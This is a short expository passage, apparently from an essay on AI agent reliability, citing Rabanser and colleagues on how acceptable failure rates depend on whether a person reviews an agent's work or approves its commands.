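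An acceptable rate depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. The same applies to harm after a mishap. A person who approves each command can stop an agent from clearing the wrong directory, but if the agent runs overnight, no one will see the log until it has finished.
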